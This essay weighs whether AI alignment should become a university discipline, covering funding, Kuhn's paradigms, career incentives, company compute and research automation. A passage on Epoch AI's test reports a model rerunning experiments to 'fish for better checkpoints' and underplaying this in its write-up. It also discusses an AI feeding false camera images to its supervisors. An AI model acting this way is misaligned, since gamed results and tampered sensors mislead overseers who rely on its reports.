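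Tenure, however, gives researchers more independence from funders than a nonprofit can. Nonprofits have no shareholders, but they do have funders, and AI safety has few of them. The foundation Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. An institute that offends its largest donor may have to dismiss staff, whereas a tenured professor who does so keeps a salary. Tenured researchers are also free to campaign. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

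Company researchers criticize their employers too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But signing a letter with 1,300 others carries less risk than publishing an unwelcome result alone, and the OpenAI review process applied to research.

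In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that many AI company leaders share his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything good with AI. If they are right, critics outside these companies lose influence over the systems that matter most.

Bengio's own history also suggests that tenure protects people who want to speak up but doesn't make them want to. He was a professor throughout the years when, by his own account, he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought AI unsafe, because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm.

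The argument works only if academics depend on AI companies much less than employees do. Tenure covers a professor's salary, but research may still rely on company grants or access to company models, and the PhD students who do much of the work need jobs afterward, often at those same companies. Researchers can test how independent academics are by checking funding records and where graduates go to work, and by comparing how often academics and company staff publish findings that embarrass a developer.

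### Results that build on one another

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that researchers in mature sciences spend most of their time on what he called normal science. They share a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements from which they learn which problems are worth solving and what a good solution looks like. Without a paradigm, all sorts of proposals seem equally promising, and researchers keep returning to basic questions.

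In complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, a new paper usually proves one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a lower bound on the steps any method needs, and a trained reader can quickly tell where it fits. Alignment had no such order in 2022, when it had at least three main programs. One modeled AI as an assistant that has to learn what people want, another sought a mathematical theory of ideal agents, and a third tried to align systems built with existing techniques. Their supporters disagreed about which was most likely to work. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, wrote in 2021 that the first step of his plan was to sort out "fundamental confusions" about agency.

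People who apply Kuhn to alignment conclude that the field has to reach normal science before it can solve its main problem. In their view, a discipline would help by training students on the same examples, giving them the same tools and rewarding them for extending one another's work. This argument is related to Whitley's theory that a field has more control over its own standards when its members agree on problems and methods.

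Kuhn's history does not quite support the conclusion, though. He observed that specialist journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum usually come with a group's first acceptance of a paradigm, so that agreement produces the institutions. Universities might create posts in alignment without being able to create agreement in the field. Management studies, for example, has a great many professors but, by Whitley's account, little agreement on problems or methods.

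Some alignment researchers have a more basic objection, that an early paradigm could commit the field to the wrong formulation of its problem. Others doubt that Kuhn is a good guide at all. His account has little systematic evidence beyond his own cases, and it concerns sciences that try to explain nature, whereas alignment researchers want to build something that works safely.

Mechanistic interpretability suggests that alignment researchers can converge quickly on a research program, and that such convergence may be a poor sign of progress. Many new researchers entered the area within a few years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the interest "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and the grantmakers associated with them. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work in the area. If Hendrycks is right, employers and funders created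 the shared program, and it could change if they lose interest. But Hendrycks is a participant in the dispute, and a well-funded research area can still produce good work.

If older fields that got their own departments while still divided later settled on common problems, then academic posts and curricula probably help to create a paradigm. In alignment, a sign of such agreement would be papers from different organizations using the same tests and extending one another's results. Even then, agreement about what to measure in present models would not show that the measurements matter for more capable ones.

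### Whether funders can build a field

Even if these arguments are right, it might be impossible to create a discipline deliberately. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) gives some grounds for optimism. Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016.

Muehlhauser found that philanthropists had tried most of the "obvious" ways to build a young academic field, such as paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, research centers and professorships, and that these often worked. But he also found that fields varied greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. Bioethics gained authority partly because American doctors had neglected the subject, while advocates of cryonics antagonized scientists in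 a neighboring field.

Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly. His method cannot yield a success rate, because failed efforts, such as a workshop series that led nowhere, may leave no record, while fields that grew leave histories and grateful donors. His conclusion is also about growth, and a field can grow a great deal without getting its own university departments.

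Muehlhauser's remarks on neoliberalism may be more useful for alignment than the general finding. Its supporters invested in academic work for decades and succeeded, but large corporations and their owners stood to gain from neoliberal ideas. He suspected that the strategy would work less well for ideas that benefit no wealthy group. Alignment is a mixed case, because AI companies gain from research that makes their products follow instructions but gain much less from research showing that they should delay a product. Deliberate field-building might therefore succeed more easily with the first kind of research.

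Building a discipline would also take time, and many of the people most worried about AI think little time remains. Leech wrote in 2020 that anyone who expected very advanced AI soon should do something other than pursue an academic career. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person who expects such AI within two years may feel unable to stand around writing papers. A student who began a six-year PhD in alignment in 2027 would finish in 2033, and would need several more years to become a professor and train a student.

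## The case that a discipline would leave the hard problems behind

Some supporters of a discipline hope it would bring alignment to what Kuhn called normal science, with shared problems and standards for solving them. Their opponents can also cite Kuhn, who thought that researchers in a mature field choose problems they expect to solve and leave out many important ones.

### Puzzles and important problems

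In the fourth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argues that scientists give years to problems whose answers they can often predict because they enjoy the challenge of getting there, as people do with a jigsaw. For Kuhn, a puzzle doesn't have to be important, but it must have a solution. If a jigsaw box held pieces from two different sets, even a very clever person would probably fail to finish it, so it wouldn't test skill. He doesn't count a cure for cancer or a lasting peace as puzzles either, because they may have no solution.

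A paradigm helps researchers choose problems they can assume are soluble. They reject others as metaphysical, as another discipline's concern, or as too much trouble. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm can "insulate the community" from socially important problems that researchers cannot state with their accepted concepts and instruments. He thought such problems could be a distraction, and that normal science advances quickly partly because researchers stick to problems that only their own lack of ingenuity could keep them from solving.

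Kuhn added that colleagues usually blame the scientist when a project fails. This is fair when the problem surely has a solution. But a student who spends four years without solving a problem that may have no solution will look much like one who lacked ability.

People's reasons for doing research can also change. Kuhn observed that many people enter science to be useful or to explore new territory, but in their daily work they are driven by the conviction that they can solve a puzzle nobody else has solved. Someone who came to alignment to prevent a catastrophe could end up absorbed in a neat problem that has little to do with that goal.

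A puzzle can still be very hard. In the eighteenth century, scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. In 1750 one scientist worked out how to apply the original law successfully. A mature field can therefore keep working on a hard problem for decades if its members trust their theory and know what a solution would look like. The critics worry about alignment problems for which researchers have neither a trusted theory nor an agreed idea of a solution.

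### What Wentworth and Soares mean by the hard problems

John Wentworth, whose 2021 plan began with clearing up confusions about agency, once hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm. In December 2024 he wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, that this hope was "basically dead." He argued that some agreement had formed, but around problems that were easy to work on. He calls what most researchers do "streetlighting," after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

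Wentworth's example of a hard problem comes from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center posed as a research problem in 2021. The problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Suppose a system guards a vault while its supervisors watch through cameras. If the system can feed the cameras a false picture, an empty vault will look the same as a full one. Wentworth regards this sensor tampering as the deep difficulty, because the supervisors can no longer find failures, test fixes or train the system on its mistakes. He thinks the real question is whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all.

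Wentworth thinks most newcomers who reach that question see nowhere to start, turn away within seconds, and then find a reason to do something easier, such as the hope that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, described a different hard problem in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn," when a system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training but its good behavior does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more children, but human abilities grew much faster through culture than through genes, and people invented birth control. Soares expects AI systems to gain many of their abilities outside training too. If so, developers could not count on training to correct a system's goals as it improved.

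Soares separates this problem from the question of which goals are good by imagining an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, yet he thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would keep pursuing even that goal after the turn. He wrote in an earlier post that year, *A central AI alignment problem*, that working out how to aim an advanced AI at all looked harder than working out where to aim it.

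Soares then asks whether each of about a dozen proposals would still work after the turn. Some researchers want to train AI systems to be truthful, but he sees no reason truthfulness would last longer than other good behavior. Others would train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares replies that the first system's concepts might become unreadable to the second just as the danger arrived. He supports interpretability research but thinks its researchers aim too low. He credits Wentworth with attacking the real problem through the theory that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, but doubts the theory is right. Soares wrote most of these exchanges as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers and did not check most of them with the real ones, so they are better evidence of his own views than of theirs.

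The hard problems that Soares and Wentworth describe overlap, since both concern systems that people can no longer correct by watching them and fixing what goes wrong. But a solution to one might not solve the other. They also explain the neglect differently. Soares calls the problem "normally hard" and fears "death by problem not assailed." Wentworth thinks that few people have enough technical knowledge to start, which he puts at roughly the level of a physicist a few years past the PhD.

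### How careers select problems

Neither man was writing about university departments, but the process Wentworth describes could operate in them. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a short training program or win a small grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, the method in which a person judges a model's answer by hearing it challenged. He produces some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. The funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily measure whether they will matter to humanity's survival. Over time, most of the people left in the field work on problems like Bob's.

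In a university, the process would take longer and involve more people. A hiring committee, some of whose members work in other specialties, can count a candidate's papers much more easily than it can tell which line of research will matter in twenty years. Students and their advisers know this, so they choose topics that will produce papers in time for the job search. The students who finish enough papers become professors, who review papers, supervise students and sit on hiring committees themselves. They are best at judging the kind of work they have done. Each new group of students has fewer teachers with experience of the hard problems.

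The result would be redirection, in which a field that has won academic posts shifts its work toward problems that are easier to solve, judge or publish. This could happen even if every professor believed that the hard problems mattered most.

To illustrate how strong this selection could be, suppose students choose between a tractable problem and a hard one, each has time for five attempts, and a committee hires only people with at least three papers.

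| Invented figures | Tractable problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt produces a paper | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Value of each paper | 1 | 30 |
| Expected value of an attempt | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least three papers in five attempts | 0.68 | 0.001 |

The expected value of an attempt is the chance that it produces a paper multiplied by the paper's value. By this measure, the hard problem is two and a half times as good a use of time. The last row is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five successes, which for the tractable problem are about 0.35, 0.26 and 0.08.

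Suppose 1,000 students split equally between the two problems. The 500 on the tractable problem produce about 1,500 papers, worth 1,500, and about 341 of the students qualify for a post. The 500 on the hard problem produce about 125 papers, worth 3,750, and probably no more than one student qualifies. The hard-problem group has contributed more than 70 percent of the value, but almost nobody from it will train the next generation.

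The outcome depends on how well the committee can judge papers. If it could see their true value and required a total of at least six, students who worked only on the tractable problem could not qualify, since their five papers would be worth five in total. About 23 percent of the hard-problem students would qualify, the chance of at least one success in five attempts. The example also assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing. In practice, committees read papers as well as count them, and a student can earn respect for an instructive failure, so the real effect is probably much weaker than in this invented example. The history of older fields and studies of peer review, both discussed later, give better evidence of its size.

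Alignment researchers already feel some of this pressure without having a discipline. One researcher commented on Wentworth's post that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. The commenter had stopped doing this, but would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress, and thought that someone with stable funding, perhaps a PhD student, could spend more time learning first. Another commenter, replying for the MATS program, agreed that its participants should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to see one or two years of funding without a six-month deadline.

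These comments weaken the case against universities. A doctorate lasts several years, and a student on a stipend may have more freedom to attempt a hard problem than a researcher who must apply for another grant in six months. The number of papers matters later, when the student looks for a job. A discipline could therefore encourage work on hard problems during the PhD and discourage it in the years just before and after.

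### Whether easy problems lead to hard ones

Most of the published replies to Wentworth are comments on the post. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, agreed that much alignment work was streetlighting but denied that the whole field had gone astray. Gao compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks learned only surface patterns and were no step toward real understanding. Many academics took little notice of OpenAI's GPT-2 model, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with size, but both turned out to matter a great deal. Gao argued that people often can't tell at the time which work leads to the central problem.

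Another commenter quoted a 2017 post by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who pointed out that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. Engineers built steam engines before the science of thermodynamics existed. But those engineers could see when a boiler burst and then build a better one. Wentworth's hard problem arises where people cannot see the failure, so they cannot learn from it in this way.

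A modest benefit to later work would be enough to justify the tractable problem in the invented example. Suppose the field learned something from an attempt at it that raised the chance of success in three later attempts at the hard problem by one percentage point each. That would add 0.9 to the attempt's value (three attempts, times 0.01, times 30), bringing it to 1.5, the same as an attempt at the hard problem. So anyone arguing that redirection is harmful has to explain why researchers would learn so little about the hard work in alignment from the easy work.

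Wentworth offered such a reason in a reply to Gao. He argued that alignment research is useful only if it will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem, which may involve changes that nobody can yet predict. He thought most work on aligning current systems failed this test, but he made an exception for interpretability, which he said might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. That is a large concession, because interpretability is a popular area with many papers on current models. In his view, then, a popular field can still be heading toward the hard problems, though he thought interpretability would reach them too late.

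*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more optimistic about what researchers have learned from present systems. The essay argues that some older worries do not apply to language models and estimates that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done, but it forecasts that researchers won't finish in time at the current pace. The percentage is one person's guess, and it counts some of the work that Wentworth would call streetlighting as progress.

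### Whether one field can hold both kinds of work

A field doesn't need everyone to work on its hardest problems, and Soares does not ask for that. He is glad that some people look for ways around the problem, and wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches to it, the odds might be good even if he expected each one to fail. In 2022 he objected to a field made up almost entirely of contingency plans.

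Individual researchers could also divide their time. In the invented example, a student who makes four attempts at the tractable problem and one at the hard problem raises the expected value of the work from 3.0 to 3.9 but lowers the chance of reaching three papers from 0.68 to 0.49. Most students would probably avoid this, so a field that wanted a mixture would have to arrange one, by reserving posts for people who work on hard problems or by leaving the riskier work to tenured professors.

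Wentworth's own remedy is close to a discipline. He wants to recruit physicists and others with similar training into a community mostly separate from the existing field, with venues where people working on the core problems would talk mainly to one another. He mentions ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, as a model. In Turner's terms, he wants some of the protection from outsiders' standards that a closed field gives its members, though he does not ask for departments or PhDs. Anyone who shares his diagnosis therefore has reason to care about who would found a discipline and whom it would hire, as well as whether one forms.

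Krueger's complaint about alignment researchers who avoid outside readers would apply even more strongly to the small group Wentworth proposes, which would withdraw from the rest of alignment. Several commenters also disputed his claim that the field went wrong by recruiting through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The MATS commenter replied that only about 20 percent of participants in the program's previous four rounds had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thought bad incentives in the AI companies were a real problem but found little insight in the proposal to recruit smarter people. If incentives are to blame, newly recruited physicists would soon face the same ones.

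### Who decides what is important

The conclusion of the invented example depends most on the assumed value of 30. If the value were below 12, an attempt at the hard problem would be worth less than an attempt at the tractable one, and the committee would be right to prefer people who finish papers. No one can measure the corresponding figure for alignment research.

Kwa argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Wentworth had linked to several lists of core problems, and each was different. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's account. Kwa concluded that most people's views of the problem must be wrong, and guessed that persisting with an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach had done alignment researchers as much harm as streetlighting. A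 hiring committee that rewarded commitment to hard problems would sometimes reward this kind of persistence.

Another commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident that ELK and debate had hit a dead end, arguing that the theoretical objections to them described worst cases and did not rule out that a combination of imperfect methods could work. If that is right, Alice gave up too early, and Bob may have been making progress.

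The choice of research topics also depends on how soon researchers expect powerful AI. One commenter argued that if it is five years away or less, researchers should stay within the methods that companies already use, because companies would not adopt a completely new approach in time. With more time, a new approach becomes a better bet. A discipline would have trouble choosing topics because its founders have trouble agreeing on a forecast.

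Two people returned to Wentworth's post when LessWrong reviewed the best posts of 2024. Kwa wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people could make progress on. The other reviewer praised the post's account of why people turn away from difficult questions, but doubted that alignment should be defined by one big problem, since researchers who followed their curiosity toward a deep understanding of AI might do excellent work without ever trying to solve it.

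Wentworth allowed that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. His selection model explains why a topic could become popular whether or not it was important. This makes popularity weak evidence of importance, but it gives no reason to think a popular topic is unimportant. To argue that particular research programs were unimportant, he relied on detailed criticisms of them, most of which he had published elsewhere.

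### The record outside universities

If academic careers were the main obstacle, researchers without them should have made more progress on the hard problems. MIRI spent two decades outside universities and paid people to work on theory without their having to satisfy a hiring committee. Soares wrote in 2022 that, at the previous decade's pace, this kind of research would take a century to produce enough understanding of minds to align them.

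Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, defends that line of research in *What Just Happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field. Ngo thinks science advances through new concepts and complains that most alignment research no longer aims to produce them. Several commenters on the retrospective were unimpressed by agent foundations, the theoretical work he admires. One had the impression that little had come of it. Another, credited with the main result of a well-known paper in the area, called it an "extremely fun field" of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems that companies are now building.

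Ngo answered that people would also have expected physics to be too messy for a simple theory before Newton, and biology before Darwin. Another commenter added that only a few people had ever come close to trying to find such a theory of intelligence. Soares estimated that three to six people were doing this kind of work with MIRI's support. If six researchers each made five attempts at the invented hard problem, there would be about a one in five chance that every attempt failed. The MIRI-supported researchers' lack of success is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless, and somewhat better evidence that freedom from hiring committees is not enough.

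MIRI may also have had problems that a university would have reduced. In a reply to Wentworth, a researcher whom MIRI had supported wrote that it had made solid contributions but had engaged too little with earlier research and become something of an echo chamber. The researcher also thought MIRI's later pessimism had persuaded many others to abandon the whole approach. A larger field with several independent centers would have depended less on one institute's morale.

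Difficult theoretical work also needs funding before it has results to show. Commenters on Wentworth's post pointed out that Darwin went years without publishable results on his main question and Einstein took about ten years to develop one of his theories. Another replied that funders cannot easily decide whom to support when good work may be unrecognizable for that long. Darwin had family money, and Einstein worked at a patent office for part of that time. Tenure is one of the few modern arrangements that will support someone through such a period, but getting it usually requires publishing enough papers to satisfy a committee.

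## The case that no separate discipline will form

Universities may not create a separate discipline of alignment, although both its supporters and the critics who fear one assume that they could. Alignment may remain a topic within machine learning. AI companies may keep the equipment and staff needed for the research. Or AI systems may take over much of the research before the first professors of alignment have trained any successors.

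### Why machine learning might keep the topic

Abbott explained why departments are hard to dislodge and also gave a reason why few new ones appear. There are far more research problems than disciplines, and problems come and go. A university with a department for each problem would have many small ones, and other universities would have little reason to hire their graduates. Disciplines teach concepts and methods that work on many problems, so they outlast any one of them. On this reasoning, alignment is a problem, and machine learning is one of the sets of methods people apply to it.

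Jacobs pointed out that no discipline can keep another out of a topic, so a department that expects alignment to attract students and grants can take it up. Its professors read the literature, add a course and supervise theses, and their students graduate with the department's existing degree.

Academics in existing fields have begun to take up interpretability. The publication Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a mentoring program for new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the demand for advisers has pushed some academics in natural language processing toward mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the motives in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These advisers kept their jobs in computer science.

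The academic job market also favors absorption. *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity by the theoretical computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that many computer science departments are advertising several positions despite falling enrollment, perhaps because they are starting AI programs. It advises applicants to mention AI in their teaching statements, since someone has to teach the courses in the new AI majors. A university that wants to teach alignment can add a course to one of those majors. Most of the hiring is at wealthy universities and the main state universities, while many others have cut back or frozen hiring. The post's evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, few universities could afford a new department at the moment, and a discipline in Jacobs's sense needs many departments.

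However, machine learning may absorb only part of alignment. The team building the *Alignment Journal* describes a field that draws on machine learning, decision theory, philosophy and game theory and has few settled conventions of method. A computer science department has more reason to hire someone who runs experiments on language models than someone who works on the theory of ideal agents, and a philosophy department may not want the theorist either. Absorption could therefore scatter alignment researchers among several disciplines and leave some without a department. Anyone who fears redirection would count that as the same loss. But the researchers left out would also have the strongest motive to build their own discipline.

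Job adverts can show whether existing disciplines are absorbing alignment or it is becoming a separate one. A computer science department that advertises a post in machine learning and lists alignment among ten areas it would welcome is absorbing the field, even if it hires an alignment researcher, because next time it may prefer one of the other nine. If alignment were a separate discipline, the advert would ask for a doctorate in alignment, and alignment researchers would choose among the applicants.

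PhD titles are weaker evidence of a separate discipline than hiring is. A university can award a PhD in AI alignment that its computer science professors run, and the graduates may then apply for the same jobs as other computer scientists. The title matters once other universities ask for it in their job adverts. The surest test is whether a department has to replace a retiring professor of alignment with another alignment specialist or can hire in whatever field is popular by then.

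### Instruments that universities do not own

Companies have far more money and computing power than universities, and the gap is growing. According to Transformer, the average PhD stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI coding agents. The heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 a day each at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August, which is about $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days.

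The industry analyst Dylan Patel expects the gap to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), he tells Dwarkesh Patel that the two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years because they earn more from it than anyone else and can outbid other buyers.

For academics, access to models may be a harder problem than cost. Resolution, a nonprofit co-founded in 2026 by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, warns that some of the most advanced models will stay out of general use long after they are built. Companies may refuse to share these models with outsiders who lack strong security, and others may also have a say in the decision. University departments, with open buildings and new students every year, would find it hard to meet those security demands.

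Chemical engineering became a discipline even though private firms owned its main instruments, industrial plants that universities could not afford to build. In 1916 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a school that sent students to work at stations inside company plants, and in 1920 it gave chemical engineering its own department. The consultant Arthur D. Little had proposed organizing the subject around steps that most plants share, such as distilling, filtering and drying. A professor could teach these without knowing any firm's trade secrets.

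Early computer science is a partial example. IBM owned many of the machines that universities used in the 1950s, and it gave large discounts to universities that agreed to teach computing. In both cases the owners wanted trained graduates and gained little by keeping students away. AI companies also need graduates, and they sell access to many of their models. But they keep the training process secret, and some alignment research could embarrass them, which was seldom true of research on distillation.

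Alignment might follow chemical engineering if its researchers found properties that most models share and studied them on models whose inner workings are public. Even Resolution plans no large training runs, although it has far more money than any university department could expect. If the important failures appear only in the most capable models, this approach would miss them. Researchers could check whether findings from older public models still hold in the newest ones.

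Higher pay outside universities is a fairly small obstacle to a new discipline. Law schools find professors even though law firms pay much better, because enough people prefer academic life. Alignment is unusual because its researchers may doubt that universities matter to the problem at all. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct alignment research at Timaeus, a small nonprofit. One departure is weak evidence, but a new discipline would need people like him to move into universities.

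### Whether AI will do the research first

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, tests whether AI systems can do a whole machine-learning project on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, without internet access, to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that shapes a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

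Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when the methods were compared at similar running times and gains that broke the spirit of the task were excluded. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which could make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human method, though they had probably seen it during training.

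*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits on more open-ended questions. An agent tried to answer the main question of each of two unpublished papers. One paper, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a subject close to alignment. The agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and additional computing for experiments. Each paper's human authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

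The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. It proposed ideas much like those of the human authors and tested them on small or artificial datasets. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half its budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a draft, it added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, but the scores were so low that bias probably did not decide the result.

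Patel's November essay cites contrary evidence from inside the companies. Staff from METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Patel also notes that OpenAI's systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

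These findings can all be true, because AI is much better at tasks with a clear measure of success. The main dispute in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, is whether AI research is such a task. Cindy Wu, a critic, argued that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot game. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen.

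That reply is less convincing for alignment. There is no comparable measure of whether a model will behave well when nobody can check it, and Wentworth's tampered cameras show how a measure can fail just when it matters. AI may therefore automate work on making models more capable some time before it automates alignment research. Inflated results like those in Epoch AI's test would be especially damaging in alignment, where a false success could persuade a company to release a dangerous system.

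The forecasts also vary widely. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50 percent chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the first outcome about a 20 percent chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power.

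A student who began a PhD in alignment in 2027 would be about halfway through it in 2030, the date Patel forecasts. On Erdil's median forecast, the same student could win tenure around 2040, just as AI became able to do the job. A discipline needs at least two generations of professors, and even the slower forecast leaves time for only one.

Automating research would not necessarily end a discipline, though. Mathematics departments have stayed open since AI solved some of the field's best-known problems, and they still teach students and try to understand the results. Automation most threatens people trying to start a new department, who have to persuade a dean that the subject will need human specialists for decades.

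### What Resolution is building

Resolution's founders might otherwise have led an academic field, but they are betting on automation. Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, started it with Murfet and others from that institute and from Timaeus. They think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, and that the methods AI companies use will not give good reason to be confident beforehand that it is safe.

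Resolution's founders plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment together, with AI systems doing much of the work. They argue that theory makes automation safer because researchers can check a proposed result against both a proof and an experiment. They also acknowledge the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found, which is that current models have less judgment than the best researchers about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People acquire that judgment through long experience and close mentoring. The founders hope Resolution's senior staff can supply it, but they are not confident that automation will work in time.

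Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. It made the decision six weeks after the first conversation. By comparison, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that supports many separate research groups. Resolution pays well above academic rates and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its research directors will choose their own topics and staff, much as heads of university laboratories do.

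Resolution will not train students, however. It does not plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that they may draw experienced researchers away from organizations that would have trained beginners. They regret this, because healthy sciences have usually depended on contact between generations, and they hope that other organizations will fill the gap. In Mullins's terms, Resolution could become a very strong cluster and still do nothing to turn alignment into a specialty. This may not matter much if automated research succeeds, but if it fails, the field will have fewer trained people to fall back on.

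### What AI-written papers do to hiring

Universities choose professors largely by their papers, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. The change is clearest in theoretical computer science, where researchers publish proofs. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, warns that authors can now solve important problems without understanding them. Such authors could not explain their results in a talk. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

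STOC therefore limited each author to five submissions, made the papers public and ended anonymous review. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Even with the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice the earlier number.

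Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports much of this but raises the concern that the videos will count against non-native English speakers. A rule at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, is a greater obstacle for outsiders. Its *2027 Author Guidelines* let authors submit only one paper on which no author has had a paper accepted at a recognized venue. If machine-learning conferences copied this rule, independent alignment researchers would need an established coauthor to submit more than one paper.

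Hiring may change too. A group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those three, for example by having them explain a proof at a blackboard. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends the proposal and asks why it took AI to put quality ahead of quantity. He repeats the old complaint that "Deans can't read but they can count," and adds that AI now writes many recommendation letters.

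Mathematicians are considering broader changes. After 32 of them met in October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urged departments to stop placing primary value on being first to prove a result and to give credit for clear exposition, good questions and new research directions. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a PhD student, asks committees to rewrite their job adverts this year so that applicants know what will count. Departments may ignore these recommendations.

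If departments do follow them, the pressure toward easy problems could weaken somewhat. In the invented example, a committee that judged papers by their value could hire about 23 percent of the students who worked on the hard problem. If AI let each student make twenty attempts instead of five at the same odds, that share would rise to 64 percent, while the typical student on the tractable problem would have twelve papers that hardly set them apart. The odds may not stay the same, though, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their ambitious goals early.

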